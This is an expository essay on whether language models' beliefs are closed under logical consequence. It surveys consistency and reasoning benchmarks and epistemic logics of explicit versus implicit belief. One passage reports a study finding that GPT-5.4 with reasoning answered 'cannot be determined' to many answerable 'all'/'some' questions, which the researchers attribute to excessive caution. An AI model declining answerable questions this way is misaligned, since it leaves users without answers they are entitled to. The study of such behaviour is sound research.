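If a tester asks each question many times and records the most frequent answer, they will find that the assistant affirms p, affirms p→q and denies q, each by two to one, even though none of the views it answers from contains a contradiction. Philosophers' theories of fragmented belief explain human inconsistency in a similar way.

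Wu and colleagues define the probability that f entails g as 1 minus the total probability of the views in which f is true and g is false. In the parcel example, no view makes both premises true and the conclusion false, so the premises together entail q with probability 1, but the majority answers still violate closure. Under the mixture, a model can therefore follow an inference within every view and still violate it across conversations.

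Nobody can observe the views directly, so the researchers vary the context. They put an irrelevant sentence before a question, such as "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They then sample 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and compute a score from 0 to 1, called C3, that is higher when the answers change less. Stable answers were more often right. On simple arithmetic problems, a correct answer had a higher C3 score than an incorrect one about 92% of the time, compared with 86% for a method that only repeats the original question. On high-school statistics, the figure for C3 was 60%, not far above guessing.

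The study, from August 2026, covers 26 models in all. Newer models gave more stable answers on the statistics questions, but stability doesn't measure closure, which is whether a model accepts what follows from its own answers. A model could deny the same consequence in every context and still get a perfect score for stability.

### Inferences from premises in the prompt

In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) give the model the premises in a benchmark of 390 case files. Each file is a set of facts and rules about something like a meeting schedule or who may enter a building. The model answers five to eight related questions about each file, saying whether the file entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it unknown. A Z3-style solver then checks whether the file and all the answers can be true together.

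When DeepSeek-R1 answered without writing out its reasoning, it got 80% of the questions right, and its answers were consistent with one another in 56% of the sets. For Mixtral-8x22B, the weakest of the five models that the study examined in depth, the figures were 74% and 46%. The prompt stated the premises and the software always chose the most probable token, so doubtful premises and random sampling can't explain much of the inconsistency. It came mostly from failures to draw the right conclusions. If errors were independent, a model with 80% accuracy would get every answer right in only about a third of sets of five. DeepSeek-R1's answers were consistent more often than that, partly because a wrong "unknown" makes no claim that could contradict another answer.

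Longer proofs give more opportunities for error. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates arguments by chaining one to seven simple forms, such as modus ponens, and filling them with random sentences so that general knowledge doesn't help. The model must classify a statement as true, false or uncertain given the premises. In a later version of the study, GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 88.8% overall and 84% on arguments with six or seven steps. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 65.6% overall. Eighteen human participants averaged 73.0%, though each answered only seven questions.

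A model that got each step right 97% of the time, and never guessed the right answer after a mistake, would complete six steps correctly about 83% of the time. Modus ponens caused little trouble, while modus tollens (from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A") and proof by contradiction lowered accuracy by 8 and 10 points. These differences don't fit an agent that finds every valid step equally easy.

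JustLogic also has a flaw, which Chen and colleagues report. The "uncertain" statements are usually missing from the paragraph of premises, whereas the true and false ones appear in it. A simple rule that uses this and similar regularities, without any reasoning, scores 79.6%. DeepSeek R1's 80.9% is therefore weak evidence of deduction, and GPT-5.5's score is better evidence.

*LogiConBench*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, comes closest to testing the possible-worlds model. In its easier task, a model receives two to five statements, each labeled true or false, and reports whether the labels contradict one another. GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and two other leading models of 2025 mostly scored between 85% and 95%. With five statements and no examples in the prompt, GPT-5 detected 96.6% of the contradictions but also wrongly reported contradictions in more than a fifth of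 the consistent lists.

In the harder task, a model has to list every consistent combination of labels for five statements. Zoe did the same kind of thing when she crossed off two of the four worlds in her yard, but five statements have 32 combinations, and the links between them are less obvious. GPT-5 gave the exact list in 34% of cases on average, and most other models did so in fewer than 1%. The task is very strict, because one missing combination makes a list wrong. But an agent that believed whatever is true in all the remaining worlds would need to get the list right, at least implicitly.

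None of these studies tested the strongest systems of December 2026, and the failures of older models are a poor guide to how those systems perform. By the time of LogiConBench, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast already scored above 95% on earlier consistency tests.

### Slips

A model can contradict itself when asked the same question again, even if no inference is involved. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked five models 270 questions ten times each, and counted the answers to a question as consistent if they supported one another more than they conflicted. GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4% and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. Asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude 4.7 said in one answer that it guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Free-text advice is harder to compare than yes-or-no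 answers, but these figures suggest that random sampling alone can produce contradictions on a few percent of questions.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* examines logical errors inside long proofs. The researchers asked nine leading models for formal proofs, took one invalid step from each proof that contained a logical error, and asked the same model in isolation whether the step was valid. In one such step, GPT-5.2 had derived A from "B or A". Every model rejected all of its own invalid steps and, on average, rated them between trivial and easy. The number of steps tested ranged from 58 for GPT-5.2 to 161 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers call this epistemic instability and measure it with an Epistemic Stability Index, which compares the inferences a model uses in proofs with its separate judgements about those inferences.

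Part of the contrast is a selection effect. The researchers picked these steps because the models had got them wrong, and a model that rarely makes mistakes will usually get the same question right the second time. GPT-5.2 made a logical error in roughly 0.9% of its proof lines. If it misjudged isolated steps equally often, it would still have a better than even chance of getting all 58 right. GPT-5, however, made errors in about 4% of its lines. At that rate it should have misjudged about six of its 160 steps, but it misjudged none, so writing a long proof does seem to make GPT-5 less reliable at easy inferences.

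These slips affect what it means to believe a rule of inference. GPT-5 can correctly judge a step invalid whenever someone asks, yet still take that step in a proof. On the simplest dispositional account, which defines belief by what a model would say if asked, GPT-5 believes that the step is invalid, but its behaviour in the proof suggests that it does not.

### With and without written reasoning

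A chain of thought should help most when a model fails because it did not carry out an inference. In April 2026, Gu and Chen tested this with 350 families of five questions (*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, 2026). In one family, the first question gives the rule that the ground is wet whenever it rains, adds that it is raining now, and asks whether the ground is wet. The other four restate the rule as its contrapositive, add a double negation, reverse the question so that the right answer is no, or change only the grammar. A model passes a family only if it gets all five right.

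With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the families. If the other versions had been as easy as the originals and errors had been independent, it would have passed about 95%. It failed more often on some versions than on others. It answered both the original and the grammatical variant correctly in 98.7% of families, but both the original and the contrapositive in only 72.4%. Switching reasoning on raised the share of families passed to 85.4%, and o4-mini, which always reasons before answering, passed 96.9%. In *Immediate Inference*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues also found systematic weaknesses in leading models on one-step inferences from statements about classes.

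The larger GPT-5.4 passed 86.6% of families both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its score on nested negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". The model replied "cannot be determined" to 119 of these 250 questions. Gu and Chen count all of these replies as errors and attribute them to excessive caution. If some of the questions move from "all" to "some", the caution may be partly justified, because modern logic counts "all A are B" as true when there are no A. A model that declines to answer also hasn't denied anything, so these replies breach full closure but not the modest norm against denying the consequences of one's assertions.

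Asking for reasoning in the prompt did much less. When Gu and Chen told GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step, without switching on its reasoning setting, the share of families it passed rose by only 1.4 percentage points. On Salla and colleagues' case files, a written chain of thought raised DeepSeek-R1's consistency from 56% to 60%, but on JustLogic it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 65.6%. The effect on the case files was probably small partly because the model reasons about each question separately, without comparing its answers.

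### Combining facts without written steps

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often failed to connect B with A. A model might learn that Anna's mother is Maria and be unable to name Maria's daughter, even though the inference takes a single step. The model had the fact in its weights but not in its context, and the question did not lead it to retrieve the fact. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. A model that cannot say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may answer correctly once the prompt gives the years of his birth and death.

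Later studies use questions that require two facts in sequence. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model must retrieve 86 and then identify element 86, radon. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "implicit reasoning" for doing this without writing out the steps. The term is largely unrelated to implicit belief, which includes consequences that nobody has computed.

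A model can easily answer such questions correctly without working through the steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may say "the United States" just because that name often occurs near hers. They therefore leave out questions whose first and last terms might have appeared together in the training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids the problem by training models on invented facts. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts without written steps, but they could succeed when one was a real fact from their original training.

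Newer models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested combinations of real facts in January 2026, choosing questions that offer few shortcuts:

| Model | Two facts in a row | Three facts in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that disables reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its answers and counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

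For Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4, these scores come from prompts that include the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain nothing relevant, but the model performs more computation as it processes them. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two facts and 18% on three. A chain of thought may therefore help partly by providing extra computation, apart from the content of its written steps.

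Retrieval seems to cause much of the difficulty. When Greenblatt supplied tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered every question with two or three steps and more than three quarters of those with four. With the tables, the model only has to match text, which is much easier than recalling who won a prize in a given year. Still, the result shows that a model can fail to combine facts from its weights even when it can follow the chain.

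If explicit belief is what a model can state without working anything out, these results mean that models that know the same facts can differ in what they explicitly believe. GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro may both know Tesla's age at death and the name of element 86, but differ in whether they can immediately name radon as the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death.

### Making the answers consistent

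ECF-Bench includes two simple remedies. One is to ask a question several times and take the answer the replies agree on. The other is to repeat the premises when asking for the conclusion. The remedies roughly halved the best models' violations, and GPT-4's rate fell from 18.7% to 9.1%. Repeating the premises changes the test, since the questions are no longer independent, but a company that deploys a model can always do it. The method in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* compares a model's answers with one another to find and repair contradictions. Across 17 models, it raised the share of consistent sets by 6.6 points on average and accuracy by 2.8 points.

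Salla and colleagues get larger gains from a solver. The model translates each answer into a formula, which the solver checks against the case file and the earlier answers. If they conflict, the solver identifies a group of answers that cannot all be true, and the model revises its latest answer or withdraws an earlier one. If two attempts fail, the system changes the latest answer to "unknown". The table gives the shares of correct answers and consistent sets for the strongest and weakest of the five models.

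| Method | DeepSeek-R1: correct | DeepSeek-R1: consistent | Mixtral-8x22B: correct | Mixtral-8x22B: consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80% | 56% | 74% | 46% |
| Chain of thought | 84% | 60% | 78% | 50% |
| Majority of 20 answers | 86% | 63% | 80% | 53% |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 76% | 80% |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 79% | 88% |

Taking the majority of 20 answers produced the most accurate answers but improved consistency only a little. As the three views of the parcel show, voting on each question separately can produce a contradiction even when each view is consistent. The solver made answers much more consistent, partly because it enforces the same condition that the test measures. The share of "unknown" answers stayed at 17% to 19%, so the gain did not come from answering "unknown" more often. Even after repair made its answers more consistent, DeepSeek-R1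 got 15% of the questions wrong.

Training can also build consistency into the weights. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, describes LoCo-LMs, a method that rewards a model during training for assigning probabilities that respect given logical constraints. Deductive closure training, the method of Akyürek and colleagues, has the model supply the constraints itself. It starts from a statement, which may come from a trusted document or from the model, and proceeds in three steps:

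1. The model writes further statements that the first one implies or contradicts.
2. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a program picks the most probable combination of labels that respects all the implications and contradictions.
3. The researchers train the model further on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the model gives "country music originated in the United Kingdom" a probability of 0.6, but gives only 0.2 to "country music originated in Europe", which follows from it. The most likely label is true for the first statement and false for the second, but together these labels violate closure. Of the permitted combinations, "both true" scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, "both false" scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and "only Europe true" scores 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The program therefore labels both statements false. Closure permits this because a believer can satisfy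 it either by accepting the conclusion or by giving up a premise.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Its accuracy in judging factual claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5% without any outside information. Training on the model's initial statements alone, without their consequences, already gave 80.0%, so the deductions account for only part of the gain. The deductions helped only when combined with the consistency check, without which accuracy was 77.5%. These figures measure how accurately the model judges single claims, not how often it still denied something that followed from its other answers.

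When a model's answers conflict, its reasons can help decide which one to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026) studies AI systems that estimate the probability of future events. When asked about related events separately, these systems often give estimates that cannot all be right. The paper's method first collects a forecast and the reasoning behind it for every question in a related group, then uses that reasoning to reconcile the forecasts. This improved both consistency and accuracy, whereas other methods improved one but worsened the other.

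## Logics that separate explicit from implicit belief

The shop's assistant may accept p ("this order is above 50 euros") and p→q (the rule, applied to this order) without accepting q ("this order ships free"). The possible-worlds model cannot represent this combination of beliefs. It suits implicit belief, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished from explicit belief in 1984. Explicit belief needs its own truth condition. Logicians have proposed several, which differ in which failures they can describe and in whether they explain any of them.

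### Lists of sentences and belief bases

The simplest repair is to attach a list of the agent's beliefs to each world in the model. The agent explicitly believes F in a world exactly when F is on that world's list. If the list contains p and p→q but not q, the assistant believes the record and the rule but has no belief about shipping. Nothing restricts the list, so it could also contain "A and B" without A, or both a sentence and its negation.

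*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini, 2018) starts from a list of the sentences an agent explicitly believes, called a belief base, and derives implicit belief from it. Standard models take as given which situations the agent considers possible. In Lorini's logic, a situation is possible for an agent if it makes every sentence in the agent's base true and fits the common ground, the information all the agents take for granted. The agent implicitly believes whatever is true in all of these situations.

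Suppose the assistant and the shop's billing program both have the order record in their belief bases, and the shop's rule is common ground. Neither base contains q (the order ships free), so neither agent explicitly believes q, but both implicitly believe it. If the assistant's base also contains "the billing program believes p", the assistant implicitly believes that the billing program implicitly believes q.

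Belief bases suit the stored text in a deployed system, such as documents and database records, and Lorini recommends them for designing conversational agents. They suit the language model itself less well, because its weights contain no list of sentences and it may read a sentence in its context without accepting it. Lorini also requires that everything in an agent's base be true together in at least one possible situation. The logic therefore can't represent an assistant that believes the rule, the record and the old page's claim that no order ships free, since these cannot all be true.

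In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella point out another weakness of a bare list. Someone must already know everything the agent believes to write it, so the list does not help anyone discover those beliefs.

### Awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1988 that an agent explicitly believes F when F is true in every remaining world and is in the agent's awareness set, a list of the sentences it is aware of. In the shop example, the only remaining world is the one where the order is above 50 euros and ships free. There p, p→q and q are all true, but if q is not in the awareness set, the assistant believes q only implicitly.

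Economists usually build the awareness set from basic statements, so that an agent is aware of exactly those sentences whose basic statements it can think about. This works for someone who has never considered a possible outcome, but it fails in the shop example. The rule p→q contains q, so an assistant that is aware of the rule is also aware of q, and it then believes q explicitly. To represent the silent assistant, the modeller has to delete q from the set by hand and keep p→q.

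An arbitrary set of this kind is still useful to an observer who cares about the result but not its cause. In an example from Halpern and Pucella, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message, but doesn't know what method Eve uses. Alice can model some worlds in which Eve is aware of the message and others in which she isn't, and assign a probability to each group. A shop owner who rents a model with secret weights is in much the same position.

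The awareness filter can only remove beliefs. As long as at least one possible world remains, everything the agent explicitly believes is true in that world, so its explicit beliefs are consistent. Awareness logic can therefore model the assistant that never thinks about shipping, but not one that accepts the rule and the record and also believes that this order will not ship free.

### Impossible worlds

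Hintikka kept the original truth condition for belief but allowed some of the worlds an agent has not ruled out to be impossible. Impossible worlds are, on one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds*, ways things could not have been. Veikko Rantala developed formal models of this kind. In the version Halpern and Pucella use, an impossible world is a list of the sentences true in it, and the list need not obey the laws of logic.

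Suppose the assistant has not ruled out an impossible world where p and p→q are true but q is not. Then it believes the rule and the record without believing that the order ships free. If the only remaining world makes p, p→q and ¬q true, the assistant believes all three, but it does not therefore believe everything, whereas an agent with no worlds left does.

Impossible worlds are a natural way to describe doubt about mathematics. The contestant who has not yet factored 8051 is undecided between a world where it is prime and one where it is not, although only the second is possible. An awareness model uses only possible worlds, and 8051 is composite in all of them, so the model has to add that he is not aware that it is composite. This makes his doubt look as if the idea had not occurred to him.

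It is less clear which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest starting from a rough description of the situation and removing only the worlds that fail a quick test. If an agent wants to know which of k numbers are prime, there are 2ᵏ combinations of answers, and only one is possible. A quick test might show that 3 is prime but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. As the agent calculates more, it removes more worlds.

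In another of their examples, which resembles a company's policies, one rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty members to do so. Someone who applies each rule separately may never notice that a woman who is both a student and a faculty member is both permitted and forbidden to play, so their rough description of the situation includes an impossible world. The shop's rule and the old page conflict in the same way over every order above 50 euros.

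A language model with many documents in its context could well answer from such a description without having checked it for contradictions. But the approach fits any set of answers unless some test limits which worlds are allowed, because a single impossible world can make exactly those answers true. To predict anything about a particular model, we would have to know which contradictions it notices.

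### Algorithms that answer questions

In 1994 Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi defined what an agent knows by what it can compute. The agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence F and returns "yes", "no" or "?". The agent explicitly knows F when the algorithm returns "yes". In the silent assistant's case, the algorithm returns "yes" to p and p→q and "?" to q. An algorithm is sound if its "yes" and "no" answers are correct about whether F is true in all the remaining worlds, so one that returned "yes" to ¬q in this case would be unsound.

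Halpern and Pucella illustrate this with a standard model of an attacker who intercepts messages. The attacker can split a message into its parts and decrypt any part they have the key for, but cannot break the encryption. The algorithm decides whether the attacker has a certain message by searching for a way to use these rules to extract it from the intercepted messages and the attacker's initial keys. If the attacker intercepts an encrypted password and later its key, the algorithm returns "yes" for the password only after the key is intercepted.

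This approach comes closest to how people test language models. In the original version, the algorithm also receives a description of the agent's current information, and a language model's context can serve as that description. But a model's answers to the same question vary, so a tester would have to treat the wording, the settings and the amount of reasoning as part of the algorithm, along with a rule for combining repeated answers.

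Even then, the definition explains less about a language model than it does about the attacker. The attacker follows a few fixed rules, so anyone can work out what the attacker will be able to read. Nobody has such a list of rules for a language model, and usually the only way to learn what its algorithm returns is to run it.

### Neighbourhood models

Dana Scott and Richard Montague independently introduced neighbourhood models around 1970. These also list what the agent believes, but the entries are sets of worlds instead of sentences. The agent explicitly believes F when the set of worlds where F is true is on the list. Number the four worlds as in Zoe's yard, so that both p and q are true in w1, only p in w2, only q in w3, and neither in w4. Then

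- p is true in {w1, w2};
- p→q is true in {w1, w3, w4};
- q is true in {w1, w3}.

If the list contains the first two sets but not the third, the assistant believes the rule and the record without believing that the order ships free.

The list contains sets of worlds, so it cannot distinguish sentences that are true in the same worlds. An agent that believes one such sentence believes them all, which means belief is still closed under logical equivalence. For example, an agent that believes 1 = 1 would also believe that 8051 is 83 × 97, since both are true in every possible world. The rule p→q and its contrapositive ¬q→¬p are also true in the same worlds, yet Gu and Chen found that with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-mini often answered correctly about one and not the other.

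Neighbourhood models, which represent an agent's beliefs as just a collection of sets of worlds, are also too permissive. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) object in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* that such an agent can believe "A and B" without believing A. Requiring the collection to be closed under entailment would prevent this, but it would also bring back logical omniscience.

### Fragmented belief

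Another idea is that an agent has several bodies of belief, each logically perfect, and uses different ones at different times. David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were fragmented and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view.

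An agent then believes F in a given situation when F is true in every world left open by the fragment active in that situation. The assistant might have one fragment that contains the record and leaves w1 and w2 open, and another that contains the rule and leaves w1, w3 and w4 open. Neither fragment settles whether the order ships free. If the fragments merge, only w1 remains open, and the assistant believes that the order ships free.

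Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo apply this idea to access to information. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses their example of a puzzle that asks for an English word ending in MT. Someone may be stuck even though they know how to spell "dreamt" and would immediately say yes if asked whether it ends in MT. Elga and Rayo describe such a person with a table of the person's credences in each situation. The person has high credence in the spelling of "dreamt" when asked about that word, but not when trying to solve the puzzle.

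Different prompts may bring up different fragments in a language model. This explains conflicts between conversations better than it explains the parcel example, where everything is in one context. Treating each conversation as a separate agent has the same limitation. Soysal raised a similar objection in 2022. A chess player can keep all the rules and the position in mind and still miss a winning move, so it seems arbitrary to say that the player's knowledge must be fragmented.

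Bjerring and Tang raise a related objection. Suppose an agent easily sees that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃, but cannot see that s₁ entails s₃. In a situation where it has access to the first two entailments, none of its remaining worlds makes s₁ true and s₂ false, and none makes s₂ true and s₃ false. So none makes s₁ true and s₃ false, and the agent also has access to the third entailment, which by assumption it cannot see. Saying that the agent lacks access in some other situation does not answer the objection, because it may fail to see the third entailment in every situation.

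*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains limited access by how a system processes its representations. Stalnaker imagined a machine that receives two whole numbers. Component A works out whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together their outputs determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine cannot act on that information until someone adds a third component that combines them. The machine is limited by this missing connection, not by conflicting bodies of belief.

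This better explains the models that could state two facts but failed to combine them without written steps. It also helps with the parcel example, since a model can have both sentences in its context and still fail to combine them correctly. However, it replaces a logic of belief with a question about mechanisms, which researchers have to answer for each model.

### What four of the approaches can express

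Halpern and Pucella compare lists of sentences, awareness, algorithmic knowledge and impossible worlds. With no further conditions, all four can represent the same states of belief. For any finite set of sentences, each approach has a model in which the agent explicitly believes exactly those sentences. The list contains only those sentences, the algorithm returns "yes" only to them, and the impossible-worlds model leaves a single world where only they are true.

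An awareness model can leave the agent with no possible worlds, so that the awareness set alone determines what the agent believes. All four approaches allow any finite set of beliefs, so none of them guarantees any general principle about belief, not even that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it.

The differences appear when the agent must consider at least one world possible. Adding probability requires some such condition, because the agent must assign the probabilities to some world.

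| Condition | Awareness | Impossible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| No possible world need remain | Any finite set of beliefs | Any finite set of beliefs |
| At least one possible world remains | Beliefs must be consistent | Beliefs must be consistent, with an extra condition on beliefs about beliefs |
| The remaining worlds have probabilities | Credences obey the laws of probability | Credences only have to lie between 0 and 1 |

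The last row matters most for language models. In an awareness model, a sentence's probability is the total probability of the possible worlds where it is true, whether or not the agent is aware of the sentence. Equivalent sentences therefore have equal probabilities, and the probabilities of q and ¬q add up to 1.

Impossible worlds remove these constraints. Suppose the assistant gives probability 0.7 to a possible world where the order ships free (q), and 0.3 to an impossible world where both q and ¬q are true. Its credence in q is 1 and its credence in ¬q is 0.3, which add up to 1.3. If neither were true in the impossible world, the sum would be 0.7. The probabilities of the worlds still add up to 1. Credences measured by how often a model assents can be incoherent in this way, so representing them requires impossible worlds rather than awareness.

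Halpern and Pucella advise choosing an approach based on why the agent falls short of logical omniscience. If the agent lacks a concept, awareness built from basic statements is the natural choice. If it lacks computing power, algorithmic knowledge works well when the modeller knows the algorithm, and a list or an awareness set works when only the result matters. Impossible worlds are best for an agent with a mistaken picture of the situation.

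Choosing a logic according to the cause of an error is good advice, but it is hard to follow for a deployed system. When the assistant quotes 4.90 euros, it may have overlooked the rule, misapplied it, or accepted a contradictory document. The quoted charge is the same in each case, so someone has to investigate the cause first.

### Why easy inferences bring back the hard ones

A model of belief should also specify which inferences an agent will not miss. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper propose a test of competence. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is, should be able to answer at once that the streets are wet. Such inferences also explain behaviour. For example, a person with fragile health who sees heavy snow and believes that snow calls for a winter jacket infers that they need one and puts it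 on.

Unrestricted lists and impossible worlds give no reason to expect any of this. They treat an agent that overlooks wet streets the same as one that cannot settle an open problem in number theory. Rasmussen accepts that we cannot expect the knowledge of an agent with limited resources to obey any closure principle except the trivial one that the agent knows what it knows. But we can still expect such an agent to make simple inferences.

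One response makes impossible worlds obey a weaker logic, such as a paraconsistent one, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. Bjerring and Skipper reply that the agent then believes every consequence that the weaker logic allows, however long the proof. Using a weaker logic also misdescribes many limited reasoners. For example, a program that runs out of time while searching for a proof in classical logic is still using classical logic.

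Another response, which requires only that every world contain whatever follows from its sentences in one easy step, still leads to logical omniscience. Long proofs consist of such steps, so each world would contain every consequence of its sentences.

*Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (Bjerring, 2013) proves that a more modest requirement has the same effect: worlds must avoid obvious contradictions, but need not contain all their easy consequences. Bjerring treats a world as a set of sentences built with "not" and "if … then". An impossible world is blatantly impossible if its sentences are blatantly inconsistent, meaning that at most one step of reasoning leads from them to a contradiction. The set {A, A→B, ¬B} is blatantly inconsistent, because one use of modus ponens gives B, which contradicts ¬B. The set {A, B, A→(B→C), ¬C} is only subtly inconsistent, because reaching C takes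 two steps.

A modeller would like to include the subtly impossible worlds and exclude the blatant ones. Bjerring shows that this cannot work if every world is complete, meaning that for each sentence it contains either the sentence or its negation. The proof has six steps:

1. Take a complete world. Suppose that it never contains both a sentence and its negation, and that it contains A→B exactly when it lacks A or contains B.
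2. Call a basic sentence true if the world contains it and false if not. Working up from shorter sentences to longer ones, one can show that every sentence in the world comes out true. So the world is possible.
3. An impossible complete world must therefore break one of the two conditions in step 1.
4. If it breaks the condition on negation, it contains some A together with ¬A, which is already a contradiction.
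5. If it contains A→B and A but lacks B, it contains ¬B, because it is complete. Modus ponens gives B, a contradiction in one step.
6. If it lacks A→B although it lacks A or contains B, it contains ¬(A→B) together with ¬A or B. But ¬(A→B) implies both A and ¬B, so there is again a contradiction in one step.

Every impossible complete world is therefore blatantly impossible. If the modeller excludes them, only possible worlds remain, and the agent is logically omniscient. If the modeller keeps them, the agent may miss the most obvious contradictions. Bjerring counts the inference from ¬(A→B) to A and ¬B as one step. Other proof systems take a few more steps, but the contradiction is still easy to find.

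A subtle contradiction cannot stay hidden in a complete world, because filling in the missing sentences shortens the path to it. Suppose the shop's rule were that an order above 50 euros ships free if the address is in France, and let r be "the address is in France". A world that contains p, r, p→(r→q) and ¬q has no contradiction within one step. But a complete world must also contain r→q or its negation. If it contains r→q, then r gives q, which contradicts ¬q. If it contains ¬(r→q), then p and the rule give r→q, which contradicts ¬(r→q).

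The natural solution is to allow incomplete worlds, which leave some sentences undecided. Bjerring suggests this but sees further problems. A world where only "A and B" is true leaves even "if A, then A" undecided, so it is too sparse to be a serious possibility for a competent agent. It is also unclear how much a world has to settle. Completeness is easy to give up for a language model, since nobody expects its context to answer every question. But incomplete worlds still lead to omniscience if each must contain all its one-step consequences.

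### What an agent can reach in n steps

Bjerring and Skipper impose no closure on belief and describe separately what the agent can infer. They write Bq for "the agent believes q" and ⟨n⟩Bq for "the agent believes q after some chain of at most n inference steps". The modeller chooses the rules and the number n.

The logic uses impossible worlds that may be incomplete or inconsistent. An n-step expansion of a world keeps all its sentences and may add others that follow from them within n steps. A possible world already contains all its consequences, so expansion doesn't change it. The formula ⟨n⟩Bq is true when each remaining world has an n-step expansion in which q is true.

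From this they prove a limited version of distribution. If q follows from some premises within n steps, and the agent believes the premises, then ⟨n⟩Bq is true. For the silent assistant, Bp, B(p→q) and ⟨1⟩Bq are true, but Bq is false. Steps are added together, so an agent that can reach p in one step and p→q in two can reach q in four, including one step for modus ponens.

The agent is still not logically omniscient, because ⟨1⟩Bq does not put q among its current beliefs. A conclusion that needs q and one further step is therefore two steps away. If the rules are complete and the number of steps n has no limit, the agent can reach everything it implicitly believes in the standard model. With n = 0, it can reach only what it already believes. Setting n is therefore much like deciding how much reasoning to allow a language model before counting its answer as its belief.

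This is the most useful repair so far for a language model, but it has two gaps. A step is one use of a rule, and some rules are harder for models than others, so a single n may not suit them all. More importantly, ⟨1⟩Bq means only that a one-step route to q exists, so it is true both of the assistant that takes this route and of the one that quotes a charge. Competence in this sense limits what an agent can miss through lack of ability, but does not predict how often the agent will use that ability. Mai (2024) has since developed a similar logic with open worlds and compared it with Bjerring and Skipper's. Other logics put a count of steps directly into the formula for belief.

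The philosopher Mark Jago answers differently. He accepts that an agent who isn't logically omniscient must miss some trivial consequence of what it knows, but holds that it is never determinate which one. If so, nobody can rationally assert that the agent misses a particular trivial consequence. This may be plausible for people, because observers have to infer their beliefs from limited evidence. It is harder to accept for the assistant that quotes a charge, because the shop's logs can show the rule, the record and an answer that conflicts with them.

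### Consequences that are part of the content

Hawke and colleagues ask which consequences of a known claim anyone who knows it must also know, however poorly they reason. Someone who knows that Jones is horrendously late knows that Jones is late. If this required an inference, some agent could fail to make it and know the first claim without the second, which seems absurd. Hawke and colleagues conclude that Jones's being late is part of the content of the first claim. Awareness sets and belief bases don't capture this, because they can include the first sentence without the second.

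Some logics give every sentence a topic as well as a set of possible worlds where it is true. The content of A includes that of B when B is true in every world where A is, and B's topic is part of A's. Someone who knows "A and B" therefore knows A. But someone who knows that 113 guests attended a ball doesn't necessarily know that the number of guests was prime, even though 113 is prime, because being prime is a new topic.

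Topics alone cannot explain the shop assistant's silence. The topic of p→q includes that of q, so the content of "p and p→q" already includes q. To know the rule and the record but not q, the assistant would have to keep them in separate fragments, and Hawke and colleagues use fragmentation as a further explanation. Within a single fragment, though, their definitions imply that an agent that knows a long set of clues as one claim also knows every answer that uses only the topics in the clues. Models given a complete case file often fail to find such answers.

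They also deny that reasoning always adds to knowledge. Beth knows Theorem 1 because a reliable tutor told her it was true, and she believes Theorem 2 because a professor, who is usually right, mistakenly told her it was true. She then correctly proves that the theorems cannot both be true. The proof leads her to reasonably doubt the tutor, so she no longer knows Theorem 1.

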